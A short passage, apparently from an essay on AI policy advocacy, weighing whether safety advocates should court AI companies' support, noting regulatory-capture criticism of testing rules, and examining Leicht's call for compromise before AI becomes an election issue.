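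Advocates could give companies a stake in safety policies, since companies that benefited from the American institute defended it and might defend some rules too. But Leicht noted in 2024 that when testing rules matched the leading developers' plans, critics called them regulatory capture, meaning that an industry had shaped the rules to suit itself. Advocates who rely on companies for support also find it harder to criticise them. De Simone thinks advocates should not trust any of the leading companies, since all are in the same race.

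Leicht wants advocates and companies to compromise before AI becomes a major election issue. He warns that if companies block every rule, advocates will draw on public anger, and the resulting laws will be much worse for the companies. This warning can persuade companies only if they believe somebody could organise that anger, so his compromise depends partly on the movement he advises against building.
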